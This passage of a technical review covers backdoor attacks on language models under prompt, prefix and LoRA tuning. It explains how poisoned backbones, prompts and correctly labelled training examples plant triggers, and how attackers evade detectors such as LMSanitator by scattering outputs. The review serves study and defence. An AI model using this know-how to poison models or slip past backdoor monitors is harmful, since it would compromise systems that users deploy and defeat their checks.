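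The any-of-six rule can also make a surviving backdoor look weak. If all six triggers override the text but lead to the same label, the attack fails on every input that already has that label. The success rate is then about 50% on a balanced two-class task, 75% on AG News and 80% on Yelp-5. POR's 74% on AG News with BERT-large fits this pattern.

The SMS results show why the difference matters. Only about 13% of the messages are spam. POR on BERT-large succeeded on 21.62% of all inputs, but Wei and colleagues also report the average of its success rates on the two classes, which was 52.40%. Together, these figures imply a success rate of about 94% on spam and 11% on ordinary messages. The backdoor therefore gets nearly all spam through the filter, even though its overall success rate is one of the lowest in the table.

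Other low figures must reflect triggers that did not control the output. The 11% rate on RTE is far below the 50% that would result if all the triggers led to one label. That system also misclassified 29% of ordinary inputs, so the rate could hardly have been so low if existing errors had counted as successes. Wei and colleagues therefore probably counted only inputs that the system otherwise classified correctly, although their written definition does not say so. If they did, the near-perfect rates on systems with poor accuracy are more meaningful than the definition suggests.

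Enron emails produced the lowest rates for both P-tuning and P-tuning v2, so the type of tuning can't be the only cause. Emails are often long, and Wei and colleagues inserted only one copy of a trigger into each. A single trigger gets a smaller share of attention in a longer text, which could explain the low rates, but they did not test this by varying the number of copies.

### Why P-tuning v2 might weaken a backdoor

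Zhao and colleagues used the same attacks on both methods and also found lower success rates with P-tuning v2. On SST-2 with RoBERTa and an attacker who knew only the task, the average was 90.43% for P-tuning v1 and 58.83% for P-tuning v2. Across BERT and RoBERTa, three datasets and three triggers, P-tuning v2 had the lower rate in 17 of 18 comparisons, though often by very little.

When the attacker had the user's data, the difference disappeared. P-tuning v2 was lower in six comparisons, higher in six and equal in six. So P-tuning v2 seems to weaken backdoors more than soft prompts do, but mainly when the user's data require the model to change.

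Zhao and colleagues attribute this to P-tuning v2 training more parameters, which they say makes it more prone to catastrophic forgetting. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that P-tuning trains about 0.01% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, and P-tuning v2 trains 0.1% to 3% as many. But neither group tested the explanation, and two of Zhao and colleagues' results count against it.

Two results suggest that training more parameters does not by itself weaken the backdoor. The first is a comparison of LoRA with P-tuning v2 on RoBERTa. With a width of 1,024, a prefix of five vectors adds five keys and five values to each layer, or 10,240 parameters. A LoRA update with *r* = 8 has 16,384 parameters for every matrix it adjusts. LoRA should therefore have had at least as many trained parameters as P-tuning v2, unless a large helper network generated the prefixes during training, which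 the paper leaves unclear. Yet the backdoor survived LoRA much better, at 86.0% on average against 58.8% for P-tuning v2. In the second result, the attack success rate for P-tuning v1 stayed stable as Zhao and colleagues added prompt vectors or widened the helper network.

Depth may be a better explanation, because a prefix can intervene directly in later layers, after the trigger has started to take effect. Wei and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. Under P-tuning v2, the average success rate over both attacks and all six tasks was 87% for the 12-layer base models and 67% for the 24-layer large models. Under P-tuning, the averages were 98% and 97%. However, the larger models may also have been harder to poison, since the attacker used the same number of training sentences for each model. Depth also can't explain why P-tuning v2 weakened the word trigger so much on RoBERTa-large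 but hardly at all on BERT-large, which has the same number of layers.

A newly trained head could also matter, because it may give all the triggers the same label. That would lower the any-of-six rate without weakening the triggers' effect on the model. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the P-tuning v2 systems had new heads and the P-tuning systems had verbalizers, so the head's effect can't be separated from the other differences between the systems. Zhao and colleagues do not state whether their systems kept the attacker's head or started with a new one.

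A mismatch between the position the attacker fixes and the position the system reads is the least likely explanation for these results. Wei and colleagues deliberately matched the two. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker creates task-specific backdoors by training the whole classifier to output a label, and so does not have to choose a vector at one position.

Survival may also depend on how much the model learns from the user's training. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the soft prompts often learned little. On BoolQ, the clean BERT systems scored about 62% with P-tuning, roughly what they would get by always answering "yes", and 72% and 73% with P-tuning v2. On RTE, the gap between the two methods was about 15 to 17 percentage points for all four models. A prompt that barely changes the model's behaviour on ordinary text is unlikely to disturb a trigger. The more effective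 method may weaken the backdoor for the same reason that it learns the task better, regardless of how many parameters it trains.

Separating these explanations would take a more controlled experiment than either group ran. It would start from one poisoned backbone, vary how many layers the prefix is applied to while keeping its total size the same, and test each version with both a verbalizer and a new head.

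### Why LoRA does not forget

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) argue that LoRA fails mainly because its update is too weak, and partly because the update points in the wrong directions. They too reject a simple account based on the update's size, in this case the common view that LoRA's low rank (a small *r*) is to blame because it restricts the update to a few directions.

Their analysis uses a single linear classifier with a frozen, poisoned weight matrix. The largest singular value of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. Call it σ for the poisoned matrix and σ_Δ for the LoRA update. For a triggered text, let ρ be the strength of the backdoor, defined so that the poisoned matrix favours the attacker's label over the correct one by ρσ, up to a constant factor. If the input vector has length one, the update can push the other way by at most *s*σ_Δ, up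 to the same factor. The attacker's label therefore wins whenever

*s* < ρσ / σ_Δ

An update of this strength may still fail, because it may not push in the right direction. Luong and Chen prove that the correct label wins once

*s* > (ρ / ρ_eff) · σ / σ_Δ

where ρ_eff measures how strongly the update favours the correct label on clean text, minus the most that the trigger can disturb it.

Suppose σ is 10, σ_Δ is 0.5, and ρ and ρ_eff are both 0.5. The backdoor is certain to survive if *s* is below 10 and certain to fail if *s* is above 20. In practice, users set *s* to a constant divided by *r*. With a constant of 16 and *r* = 8, *s* would be only 2.

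The rank *r* appears in neither condition, so in this simple model even an update of rank one could defeat the backdoor if it were strong enough and pointed the right way. When Luong and Chen measured LoRA updates in BERT and RoBERTa, the largest singular values were far below those of the original weights at every layer. The updates also overlapped slightly with the main directions of the original weights, which may include directions that respond to the trigger. (Their proposed remedy is a regularised form of LoRA.)

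They argue that the updates are weak because a model poisoned on a similar task already performs fairly well on the user's task, so LoRA has little to add. Before any tuning, RoBERTa poisoned on IMDB reached 81.27% accuracy on SST-2, and BERT poisoned on movie reviews reached 86.19% on CR. But LLaMA poisoned on IMDB reached only 51.13% on SST-2, about the level of guessing. LoRA had a lot to add in that case, yet in a similar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the word and sentence triggers still succeeded 100% of the time on LLaMA after LoRA. High initial accuracy therefore can't be the only reason that LoRA preserves backdoors.

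The formula also describes only one linear layer, whereas LoRA usually adjusts many layers whose effects can build up. Still, the formula's emphasis on the strength of the change fits the order of the RoBERTa results better than parameter counts do. Prefix tuning altered the internal vectors of Qwen2.5-3B far more than LoRA did, and it also weakened the backdoor more in RoBERTa. No one appears to have measured both effects in the same model.

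### Newer models and text generation

The largest models in these comparisons, LLaMA-7B, Vicuna-7B and MPT-7B, all date from 2023. Zhao and colleagues used these text-generating models only for classification and reported no P-tuning v2 results for any of them. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no measurements of inherited backdoors under soft-prompt or prefix tuning on newer text-generating models.

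*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that representative attacks on open models lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning that changed the weights. Methods designed to prevent forgetting during training on a series of tasks made backdoors more persistent, as long as the methods preserved the model's performance on the attacked task.

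Most results on text generation concern backdoors planted during tuning rather than inherited ones. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) tested LoRA with LLaMA-3.2-3B on instruction following and found attack success rates of 84.85% to 88.89%. The poison was in the tuning data, so these rates measure how well LoRA learns a new backdoor, not whether it preserves an old one. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes an attack on summarisation and text generation that uses prefix tuning, but the attacker again plants the backdoor during tuning.

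Extrapolating from the older classification results would be risky. Li and colleagues found in 2026 that the effectiveness of attacks depends heavily on the model and does not rise steadily with size. A kind of backdoor that transfers from one language to another had worked almost perfectly on larger models in earlier research, but it failed completely on the models they tested, which had 1 to 4 billion weights. The results for LLaMA and Vicuna after full fine-tuning, 34% and 99% respectively with the same trigger and task, suggest that even closely related models can differ greatly.

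## Attacks designed around prompt tuning

Most of the attackers discussed so far poison a backbone without planning for a particular tuning method. Other attacks are designed around prompts. The attacker may hide the backdoor in a trained prompt, in the user's training examples, or in a backbone prepared for the user's later tuning. The backdoor's location determines whether users can avoid it by training their own prompt.

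In the earlier notation, a backbone with weights θ and a prompt *p* gives the output *f*(*x*; θ, *p*). An attacker who controls only *p* loses all influence over the output when the user replaces it with a new prompt *p*′, because nothing in *f*(*x*; θ, *p*′) comes from the attacker. An attacker who controls θ still has influence after the replacement. For instance, most of the backdoors that Zhao and colleagues planted in backbones survived the training of new prompts.

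### A backdoor in the prompt

*ELBA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on large language models, gives a general objective for attacks that store the backdoor in added parameters. The attacker looks for the added parameters that minimise

loss(clean text, correct label) + λ · loss(triggered text, attacker's label)

where λ sets the balance between doing the task and obeying the trigger.

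Du, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *PPT* (short for "poisoned prompt tuning"), applied this idea to soft prompts. Their attacker freezes a clean backbone and trains 20 prompt vectors. The training data are the clean texts plus one poisoned text for every ten clean ones. To make a poisoned text, the attacker takes an example from another class, inserts the rare word "cf" and changes the label to the target class. The finished prompt lets the backbone do its task, but makes it fill the blank with the target label word whenever "cf" appears. (The paper writes the second loss as a count of failures, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly. The training presumably used an ordinary loss on the target label.)

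Du and colleagues tested the attack on eight two-class tasks with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5. The trigger produced the attacker's label on at least 99.19% of inputs in every case. On the six tasks with a single input text, the same trigger produced that label on at most 10.5% of inputs with a clean prompt, and poisoning changed clean accuracy by less than 1.2 percentage points. T5 was more fragile on the two tasks that compare a pair of texts, and its accuracy on one of them, QNLI, fell from 92.5% to 81.4%.

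This attacker chooses the label, unlike one who relies on predefined vectors. On movie reviews with five sentiment classes, one prompt held five backdoors, one for each class, with average success rates of at least 99.27%. Accuracy with T5 fell from 55.1% to 42.0%, although Du and colleagues say the backdoors did not damage accuracy.

A prompt needs very little capacity to hold a backdoor. A single vector was enough for a 99% success rate at the usual level of poisoning. The number of poisoned examples mattered more. With only 0.3% of the SST-2 data poisoned, or about 180 texts, the backdoor in the 20-vector prompt succeeded 99.2% of the time on T5, 86.4% on BERT and 21.3% on RoBERTa. Enlarging the prompt to 50 vectors raised the RoBERTa rate to 69.6% but left the BERT rate unchanged.

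The attack also worked with several label words per class. A learned verbalizer made the attack stronger but lowered clean accuracy, which Du and colleagues attribute to the poisoned examples distorting the trained class vectors.

### Why a user might accept someone else's prompt

The obvious objection is that users can train their own prompts. *BADBONE* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that poisoned prompts in general stop working as soon as the victim chooses a different one. Training a prompt also takes fairly little compute, since twenty vectors for BERT-base contain only 15,360 numbers.

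A poisoned prompt is therefore dangerous mainly to people who use prompts trained by others. They may lack the labelled data or expertise to train their own, or they may pay a provider to do it. Du and colleagues point to OpenPrompt, a toolkit that lets users load such prompts. Checking the backbone would not protect these users, because only the prompt is poisoned.

The tests in *PPT* also suggest which prompts a user might keep. When Du and colleagues used a prompt trained on movie reviews for spam or toxicity detection, its trigger still worked on 83% to 100% of inputs. But clean accuracy was between 18% and 70%, so few users would deploy it. A user might more plausibly keep a prompt trained on one collection of toxic tweets and used on another. That prompt had a clean accuracy of 80% to 83%, close to that of a clean prompt trained on the second collection, and an attack success rate of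 at least 99.8%. The attack did not always transfer reliably between similar datasets, though. When the prompt moved from SST-2 to the longer reviews of IMDB, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time on T5 but only 31.1% on RoBERTa.

Users may also download a prompt and train it further, which these tests did not cover. *Fewer is More* (Hong and Wang, 2023) describes *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) as an attack for this situation. The attacker releases poisoned weights for a light tuning module, and the victim starts further training from them.

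Freezing the backbone doesn't protect this kind of backdoor from being forgotten, because the user's training changes the parameters that contain it. The attacker has to make the backdoor persist in some other way. The user can easily avoid it by starting training from random values instead.

### BadPrompt and very small training sets

The small datasets often used with prompt-based methods make poisoning difficult, because a few mislabelled texts among 32 can ruin the system's accuracy, and the victim will notice. *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) adapted four older attacks to this setting. The two with the highest success rates left clean accuracy at around 50% on two-class tasks, no better than guessing.

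BadPrompt tries to avoid this by fitting the triggers to the task. The attacker first trains a clean system and picks random combinations of words from texts that already have the target label. The attacker keeps those that the clean system assigns to that label most confidently, then discards any whose internal vectors are close to the average for the other classes, because they would cause mistakes on ordinary text. About 20 candidates are enough.

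The second step is meant to choose the best candidate for each text. If *e*ᵢ is the embedding of candidate *i* and *e*ⱼ that of text *j*, the probability of choosing the candidate is

αᵢ = exp((*e*ᵢ ⊕ *e*ⱼ)·*u*) / Σₖ exp((*e*ₖ ⊕ *e*ⱼ)·*u*)

where ⊕ joins two vectors end to end and *u* is a trained vector. Gradients cannot pass through a choice between separate words, so training uses a weighted blend of the candidates instead.

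As printed, this formula cannot adapt the choice to the text. Split *u* into *u*₁, which multiplies the candidate's embedding, and *u*₂, which multiplies the text's. Every term then contains the same factor, exp(*e*ⱼ·*u*₂), which cancels and leaves

αᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ·*u*₁) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ·*u*₁)

As the paper describes the method, the input text does not affect which candidate is chosen. The software may include a nonlinear step that the paper omits. Otherwise, the method learns which candidates work best overall, and the choice varies between texts only because of random noise. Compared with always using the top-ranked candidate, the second step raised the success rate from 72.0% to 97.1% on one set of movie reviews, but only from 97.0% to 97.1% on SST-2. These results are compatible with both explanations.

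Cai and colleagues tested BadPrompt on RoBERTa-large with 16 examples per class and two methods of training continuous prompts, P-tuning and DART. Across five tasks, attack success rates ranged from 89.4% to 99.2% and clean accuracy from 85.0% to 92.2%. Some of that success may not depend on the backdoor, because the attacker chooses words that a clean system already associates with the target label.

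BadPrompt trains the prompt and the backbone's weights together, so the backdoor is not confined to the prompt. The attacker in this scenario is a service provider who receives a few examples from a user, starts from a clean backbone and returns a finished system. If the user replaced only the prompt, the altered weights would remain, and Cai and colleagues did not test whether the trigger would still work. To be safe, the user would also have to restore the original backbone.

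### Poisoned examples with correct labels

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the user's training data without tampering with the model. The user might notice mislabelled examples, though, since someone with only 32 examples could read them all. *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes ProAttack, which uses no wrong labels. Its trigger is the template itself, whereas BToP inserts an extra word.

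The attacker needs at least two templates. The attacker puts some examples of the target class in the trigger template, such as "What is the sentiment of the following sentence?" followed by a blank, and all other examples in a different one. Every label is correct, but the trigger template appears only with the target class, so the model can learn to rely on it. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts a text from another class in the trigger template.

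The table shows results for BERT-large on SST-2, with 16 training examples per class.

| Examples with the trigger template | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.83% | 88.25% |
| 4 | 41.12% | 81.88% |
| 6 | 84.21% | 83.96% |
| 8 | 96.49% | 81.11% |
| 10 | 99.56% | 80.40% |

Clean accuracy probably falls because the ordinary template, which all clean test inputs use, becomes a weak sign of the non-target class. With ten poisoned examples, the template appears with six examples of the target class and 16 of the other class.

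Across five tasks and four models, including the text-generating GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, the main few-shot attack success rates were between 83.5% and 100%. The paper lists the movie-review dataset MR among the tasks where six poisoned examples gave a success rate above 95% on GPT-Neo, but the corresponding table shows 63.8%.

The user's own training creates this backdoor by linking the template to the label. It is not inherited from the backbone, which is clean when the user starts. If the user trains a new prompt on the same data with the templates still attached, the model may learn the backdoor again, even from a fresh copy of the backbone. If the user first replaces the templates with a single one for every example, no poison should remain, because the texts and labels were already correct.

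The attacker also needs some control over the template once the system is deployed. A deployed classifier normally wraps each incoming text in its own template, so the attack best suits services that accept complete prompts. The attack could lead to an inherited backdoor if the user published the trained model and someone else adopted it as a backbone.

### Poisoning a backbone with the user's tuning in mind

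Hong and Wang's attack, PETA, puts the backdoor in the backbone and assumes that the user will train new parameters on clean data. The attacker, who knows the task and, in the basic version, the tuning method, simulates the user's training while poisoning the model.

Let δ be the parameters that the user will add. The attacker solves

minimise over θ: *L*_attack(θ, δ\*(θ))

where δ\*(θ) is the value of δ that minimises *L*_user(θ, δ)

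The inner problem simulates a user tuning δ on clean examples. The outer problem adjusts θ so that, after this tuning, the model assigns the correct labels to clean texts and the attacker's labels to triggered texts.

A model with two parameters shows why it helps an attacker to anticipate the user's tuning. The attacker sets θ, and the user then tunes δ. A clean text scores θ + δ, which should be 1, and a triggered text scores 3θ + δ, which the attacker wants to be 4. An attacker who ignores the tuning assumes δ = 0 and sets θ to 4/3. The user then corrects the clean score by setting δ to −1/3, which lowers the triggered score to 3.67. An attacker who anticipates the correction knows that δ will be 1 − θ, so the triggered score will be 2θ + 1. They set θ to 1.5, the user sets δ to −0.5, and the scores are 1 and 4, as the attacker intended.

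Fully solving the inner problem after every change to a real network would take too long, so Hong and Wang alternate between updating δ on the user's loss and θ on the attacker's. At the end, they discard δ and publish θ.

Hong and Wang tested PETA on RoBERTa-base with three light tuning methods: prefix tuning, LoRA and adapters, which are small networks inserted into each layer. With each method, the user trained 0.5% as many parameters as in full fine-tuning. The triggers were a fixed sentence, a grammatical pattern and a paraphrase in the style of the Bible. The success rate was the share of triggered texts from other classes that received the attacker's label. After prefix tuning, it ranged from 97.25% to 100% across three tasks and all three triggers.

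The attacker may guess the tuning method wrongly. The next table shows what happened on SST-2 with the Bible-style trigger.

| Method the attacker simulated | Method the user chose | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Prefix tuning | 96.20% | 82.43% |
| LoRA | Adapters | 96.61% | 90.61% |
| Adapters | Prefix tuning | 93.33% | 80.18% |
| Adapters | LoRA | 96.71% | 91.21% |
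| Prefix tuning | LoRA | 25.46% | 92.15% |
| Prefix tuning | Adapters | 39.22% | 91.49% |

An attacker who simulates LoRA or adapters can still backdoor the model of a user who chooses prefix tuning, though clean accuracy is lower than the 88.52% reached when the attacker guesses the tuning method correctly. Hong and Wang call these mismatched classifiers no longer functional, which is too strong for an accuracy of 80% or more on a two-class task. Attacks that simulated prefix tuning transferred poorly to the other methods.

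Another of their experiments suggests why. They removed the tuned parameters from the finished systems, keeping only the classifier head. Backdoors prepared for LoRA or adapters worked as well as before or slightly better. With prefix tuning, the success rate of the Bible-style trigger fell from 97.64% to 53.70%, and that of the grammatical trigger from 99.69% to 46.13%. The backdoor the attacker had trained for prefix tuning apparently depended partly on a prefix being present.

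Hong and Wang attribute the drop to a mismatch between the new head and the backbone's original vectors. The mismatch can't be general, because removing the prefix slightly raised clean accuracy with these two triggers. The head still worked on ordinary reviews and failed mainly on triggered ones.

It is less clear how much the simulation itself contributes. In *PETA* (2023), a later version of the paper, Hong and Wang compared the full attack with one that poisons the backbone without simulating tuning. On offensive-language detection, simulation raised the success rate from 81.58% to 87.24% with LoRA and from 84.65% to 96.61% with adapters. On AG News it added less than 0.2 percentage points, because the simpler attack already succeeded more than 99% of the time. Simulation helped more when the attacker had to use a different dataset from the one used for tuning. When the backbone was poisoned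 on AG News and tuned on tweets, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with simulation and 86.67% without, but an older attack that poisons the lower layers also reached 100%.

The later version omits prefix tuning, so it does not show whether simulation is necessary for that method. The benefit of simulation could be small because a frozen backbone already preserves many ordinary backdoors.

### The same idea in image models

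Yang and colleagues developed a similar attack for image classifiers in 2026. The victim downloads a frozen model trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 image classes, and adapts it to a new task by training a visual prompt. In the main experiments, this prompt is a border 30 pixels wide around a 224 × 224 image, with 69,840 trainable parameters. A fixed table maps ten of the ImageNet classes to the ten classes of the new task, much as a verbalizer maps label words to classes.

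BadBone alternates between two phases. The attacker first freezes the model and trains a prompt, as the victim would, but never gives this prompt to the victim. Then they freeze the prompt and train the model with a three-part loss to assign the attacker's label to triggered images, the correct labels to clean images from the new task, and the original labels to ImageNet images. Two rounds of this were enough for the attack to work.

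On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attack on the ResNet50 model succeeded 98.66% of the time after the victim trained a new prompt, compared with 12.44% for a clean backbone. With the smaller ResNet18, the attack succeeded 97.28% of the time when the victim used a patch at a fixed position instead of a border. The backdoor therefore does not depend on the victim choosing the same kind of prompt as the attacker.

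The poisoned backbone was also much better at the victim's task. With ResNet50, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.04%, compared with 51.58% for the clean backbone, because the attacker had trained the model on similar images. A victim comparing backbones might well prefer the poisoned one. But accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.15% to 72.03%, which could reveal the attack.

A defence called CLP stopped the attack on ResNet18 but lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 52.1%, which Yang and colleagues count as a failure. A clean ResNet18 reached only 54.1% on the same task, so most of the accuracy lost under CLP had come from the attack.

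Yang and colleagues argue that the backdoor is hard to detect because it stays dormant until both a trained prompt and the trigger are present. Their evidence is doubtful. They report that, without a prompt, the clean and poisoned ResNet50 models had exactly the same error rate on triggered ImageNet images, 24.16%. But the poisoned model got about 28% of ordinary ImageNet images wrong, and adding the trigger, a white square, should hardly have made it more accurate. Both rows of the table may mistakenly show results from the same model.

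The attacker must also know the victim's task, and the victim must use the attacker's mapping between classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may work less well with another mapping. When they poisoned a model using photographs of faces and the victim adapted it to CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 79.26%, but clean accuracy was 11.5%, barely above the 10% expected by chance and too low for anyone to deploy the system.

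The study shows in principle that an attacker can prepare a frozen network for prompts that do not exist yet, and that the attack isn't limited to text. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed with soft prompts or prefixes in language models. The networks in the study recognise images by convolution, which compares neighbouring pixels, and have no attention mechanism in which a prompt could compete for weight. Their prompts change the pixels at the input and add nothing at later layers. The networks also choose from a fixed list of classes instead of generating text. The closest test on a language model is still PETA with prefix tuning, which dates from 2023 and used only RoBERTa-base.

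## Detecting triggered inputs when the backbone is frozen

Training only a prompt leaves the backbone's response to a trigger largely intact, but this stability can also help users detect triggered inputs. If triggered texts still produce almost the same output vector after tuning, a user who knows that vector can check for it whenever the system runs. Because the user initially knows neither the vector nor the trigger, a defence has to recover the vector from the backbone, or recognise triggered texts by their wording or by how the model responds to them.

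### Filtering out words that do not fit

The simplest defence examines only the text. ONION, a 2021 filter by Qi, Chen and colleagues, relies on a trigger such as "cf" looking out of place. It deletes each word in turn and measures how much the text's perplexity changes. Perplexity is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability, so a word is suspect if deleting it lowers the perplexity sharply. To defend against BToP, Xu and colleagues proposed a simplified version that removes every word whose deletion lowers the perplexity at all.

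Wei and colleagues tried the simplified filter on four systems with frozen backbones. On RTE with RoBERTa-base, it reduced BToP's success rate from 100% to 35.7% and POR's from 99.0% to 36.1%. On Yelp-5 with RoBERTa-large, it reduced POR's success rate only from 86.7% to 66.3%. Clean accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points on average, presumably because the filter also deleted useful words.

The triggers were rare words, which should be the easiest kind to filter out. However, any one of the six could activate the backdoor, so the filter could fail by missing just one. A trigger that is an ordinary sentence should be even harder to catch, because each of its words fits the words around it.

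### Searching for the planted vectors

Wei's group developed LMSanitator, a defence that looks for the backdoor in the backbone. Earlier detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger by adjusting an input until the model gave every text the same label. This is difficult because words cannot change in small steps. The group tested a leading detector of this kind, PICCOLO, on 12 backbones poisoned with POR. Twenty searches per backbone produced only eight apparent triggers in total, none of them real.

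LMSanitator searches for the predefined vectors instead. It does not need the trigger's actual words, because any input that sets off the backdoor will reveal the vector. The user makes two frozen copies of the backbone and feeds both the same clean sentences, 2,000 of them in the experiments. In one copy, the user also inserts seven trainable vectors at a random point among the word embeddings. Training adjusts only these seven vectors, to minimise

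*L*_distance + *L*_diversity + 0.5 · *L*_path

- *L*_distance falls as the output moves away from that of the unaltered copy. Ordinary words change the output much less than a trigger does.
- *L*_diversity falls as the outputs for different sentences become more alike, since a trigger gives them all nearly the same vector.
- *L*_path is meant to steer the search away from vectors it has already found.

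On BERT-base, the search found three distinct vectors after 53 restarts with the path loss, but only two after 1,000 restarts without it. The printed formula is odd, though, because it rewards distance from the farthest vector already found, even though the search is most likely to find the nearest one again.

Most searches fail because small changes to the seven vectors usually have almost no effect on the loss. With one vector planted in RoBERTa-large, only about one search in 20 succeeded. LMSanitator therefore restarts the search many times from different word embeddings. It begins with large steps and makes them a hundred times smaller when changes to the vectors start to affect the loss strongly.

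LMSanitator then discards candidates whose trained inputs contain values outside the range of real word embeddings, since extreme inputs can produce strange outputs even in a clean model. It also discards candidates whose outputs vary too much between sentences. It measures similarity with an entropy that cannot exceed log 32, or about 3.466, for a batch of 32 sentences. A candidate needs at least 3.446, so its outputs must be almost identical. If any candidate remains, LMSanitator reports a backdoor. The user can then choose another backbone, or keep this one and monitor its outputs.

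### Comparing signs

The monitor reduces each recovered vector to its signs, so that (0.5, 0.1, −0.7) becomes (+, +, −). It does the same with the backbone's output for each incoming text and counts the positions where the signs agree. If more than 80% agree, it treats the text as triggered. This comparison still works when the user's prompt shifts the output moderately, because a number that the attacker trained towards 1 has to fall by about 1 before its sign changes.

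To remove the trigger, LMSanitator deletes one word at a time and checks the output again. If no single deletion brings the match below the threshold, it tries pairs of neighbouring words, then longer runs of words. A 20-word review needs up to 20 more passes through the model for a one-word trigger and up to 57 for a three-word trigger. Once the match falls below the threshold, LMSanitator classifies the remaining text.

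The threshold of 80% looks very safe if each sign in a clean output is an independent coin toss. The number of matches *N* among *d* positions then follows a binomial distribution:

*N* ~ Binomial(*d*, 0.5)

For *d* = 1,024, clean texts average 512 matches, with a standard deviation of 16. The threshold is 819 matches, about 19 standard deviations above the average. Wei and colleagues calculate that a clean text exceeds the threshold with probability 2.6 × 10⁻⁸⁸, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶⁶ for the smaller models with *d* = 768.

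These figures are correct only if the signs match independently, which is unlikely to hold exactly because one network produces all the numbers from the same text. Suppose the 1,024 signs came in 16 blocks of 64, and all the signs in a block matched or failed together. A clean text would then have about a 1.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, because it would need only 13 or more blocks to match by chance.

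Individual signs also aren't equally likely to be positive or negative. The group found that an attacker who knew which sign was more common at each position could raise the chance of a match to as much as 0.75. With 1,024 positions, the probability of a false alarm would then be 0.007%, but this calculation also assumes that the signs are independent.

The measurements are better evidence than the formula. In most of the systems tested, clean texts matched a recovered vector at fewer than 70% of positions, while triggered texts matched at more than 90%. In the four systems examined closely, no clean text crossed the threshold, and the defence changed clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

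### How much LMSanitator finds

Wei and colleagues tested LMSanitator's detection on 480 clean and 480 poisoned models, with 30 restarts per model. It classified 92.8% of the models correctly, missing 40 poisoned models and raising 29 false alarms. Among the four backbones, accuracy was lowest on RoBERTa-large, at 85.4%. There LMSanitator missed 11 of 30 models poisoned with NeuBA and 13 of 30 poisoned with a version of POR for recognising names.

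The results may be less useful on a public hub, where poisoned models are presumably much rarer than in the test. If one model in 100 were poisoned, about 87% of alarms would be false at the same error rates. A user with good alternatives would lose little by rejecting a harmless model, but a hub could not remove models on this evidence alone. The user also has to choose thresholds for each type of backbone. The group chose theirs by poisoning five extra models of each type with BToP.

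Finding every planted vector takes longer than detecting a backdoor. With 1,000 restarts on each of 42 poisoned models, LMSanitator found 239 of 252 vectors. Detection took 6 to 44 minutes per model on one RTX 3090 graphics card, but a full search took 3.4 to 24 hours. An attacker can poison RoBERTa-large in just over an hour on the same card, while the user needs about 11 hours to search it. LMSanitator also found 11 of the 12 vectors in two poisoned models that NeuBA's designers had published on Hugging Face.

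The search found some vectors that the attacker had not planted. These were combinations that appear when a text contains two triggers. Two perpendicular vectors of 1s and −1s agree in half their positions. If they cancel in the other half and leave random signs there, their combination matches each of them at about 75% of positions, just below the threshold. The user should therefore keep the combinations on the list, because an attacker could otherwise evade the monitor by using two triggers at once.

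The group then measured attack success with the monitor in place, using the same 72 combinations of task, backbone and attack they had tested without a defence. They again used BToP against the P-tuning systems, and POR and NeuBA against P-tuning v2.

| Attack | Systems | Success below 1% | Success below 5% | Highest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BToP | 24 | 22 | 23 | 26.7% |
| POR | 24 | 15 | 20 | 23.6% |
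| NeuBA | 24 | 3 | 7 | 37.1% |

This is a best case, because the group added to the monitor's list any planted vector that the search had missed. They argue that an attacker would not know which vectors the user had found. But the attacker in their own scenario can query the system and could try all six triggers until one worked, so a single missing vector could be enough for the attack to succeed.

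The monitor works best with P-tuning, probably because soft prompts change the output vectors least. If tuning moves a trigger's output away from the predefined vector, the trigger becomes harder to detect but can still cause errors. In a name recognition test on the OntoNotes dataset with BERT-large, a trigger lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed and false names, by 86 points without the monitor and 62 points with it.

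### Attackers who expect the search

An attacker who knows about LMSanitator could plant fewer vectors to try to avoid detection, but would then have less choice of labels. With only one or two vectors, the detection rate was 77% to 93% on RoBERTa-large and at least 90% on the other three backbones.

Scattering the outputs is more effective. The attacker adds a loss that makes the outputs for the same trigger differ between texts, so the search no longer finds a single point. Wei and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-base on AG News. In the table, the weight is the strength of the scattering loss, and the fourth column shows how often a trigger produced the label the system assigned to the trigger on its own.

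| Attack and weight | Clean accuracy | Any trigger causes an error | Trigger gives its own label | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR, 5 | 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| POR, 6 | 89% | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| POR, 7 | 88% | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| BToP, 60 | 87% | 99% | 91% | 93% |
| BToP, 70 | 87% | 86% | 52% | 63% |
| BToP, 80 | 85% | 32% | 14% | 0% |

Scattering reduces the attacker's control because the outputs fall into the regions of different labels. The intermediate settings are the most worrying, since POR with a weight of 6 still caused an error on 78% of texts while LMSanitator missed half of the models. That may be enough for an attacker who can try several triggers and only needs the system to be wrong.

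Another modification kept the triggered outputs, as a group, close to the clean ones. It did not noticeably reduce clean accuracy, but it lowered POR's success rate faster than its detection rate. At the setting where LMSanitator still detected 60% of the models, POR succeeded on only 40% of inputs. BToP remained more effective, succeeding 84% of the time even at the strongest setting, where LMSanitator detected 77% of the models.

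### Confidence after training on random labels

Zhao and colleagues' defence, PSIM (Poisoned Sample Identification Module), uses the model's confidence instead of its output vectors. It relies on a task-specific backdoor tying the trigger to a label so firmly that the model gives that label a probability close to 1.

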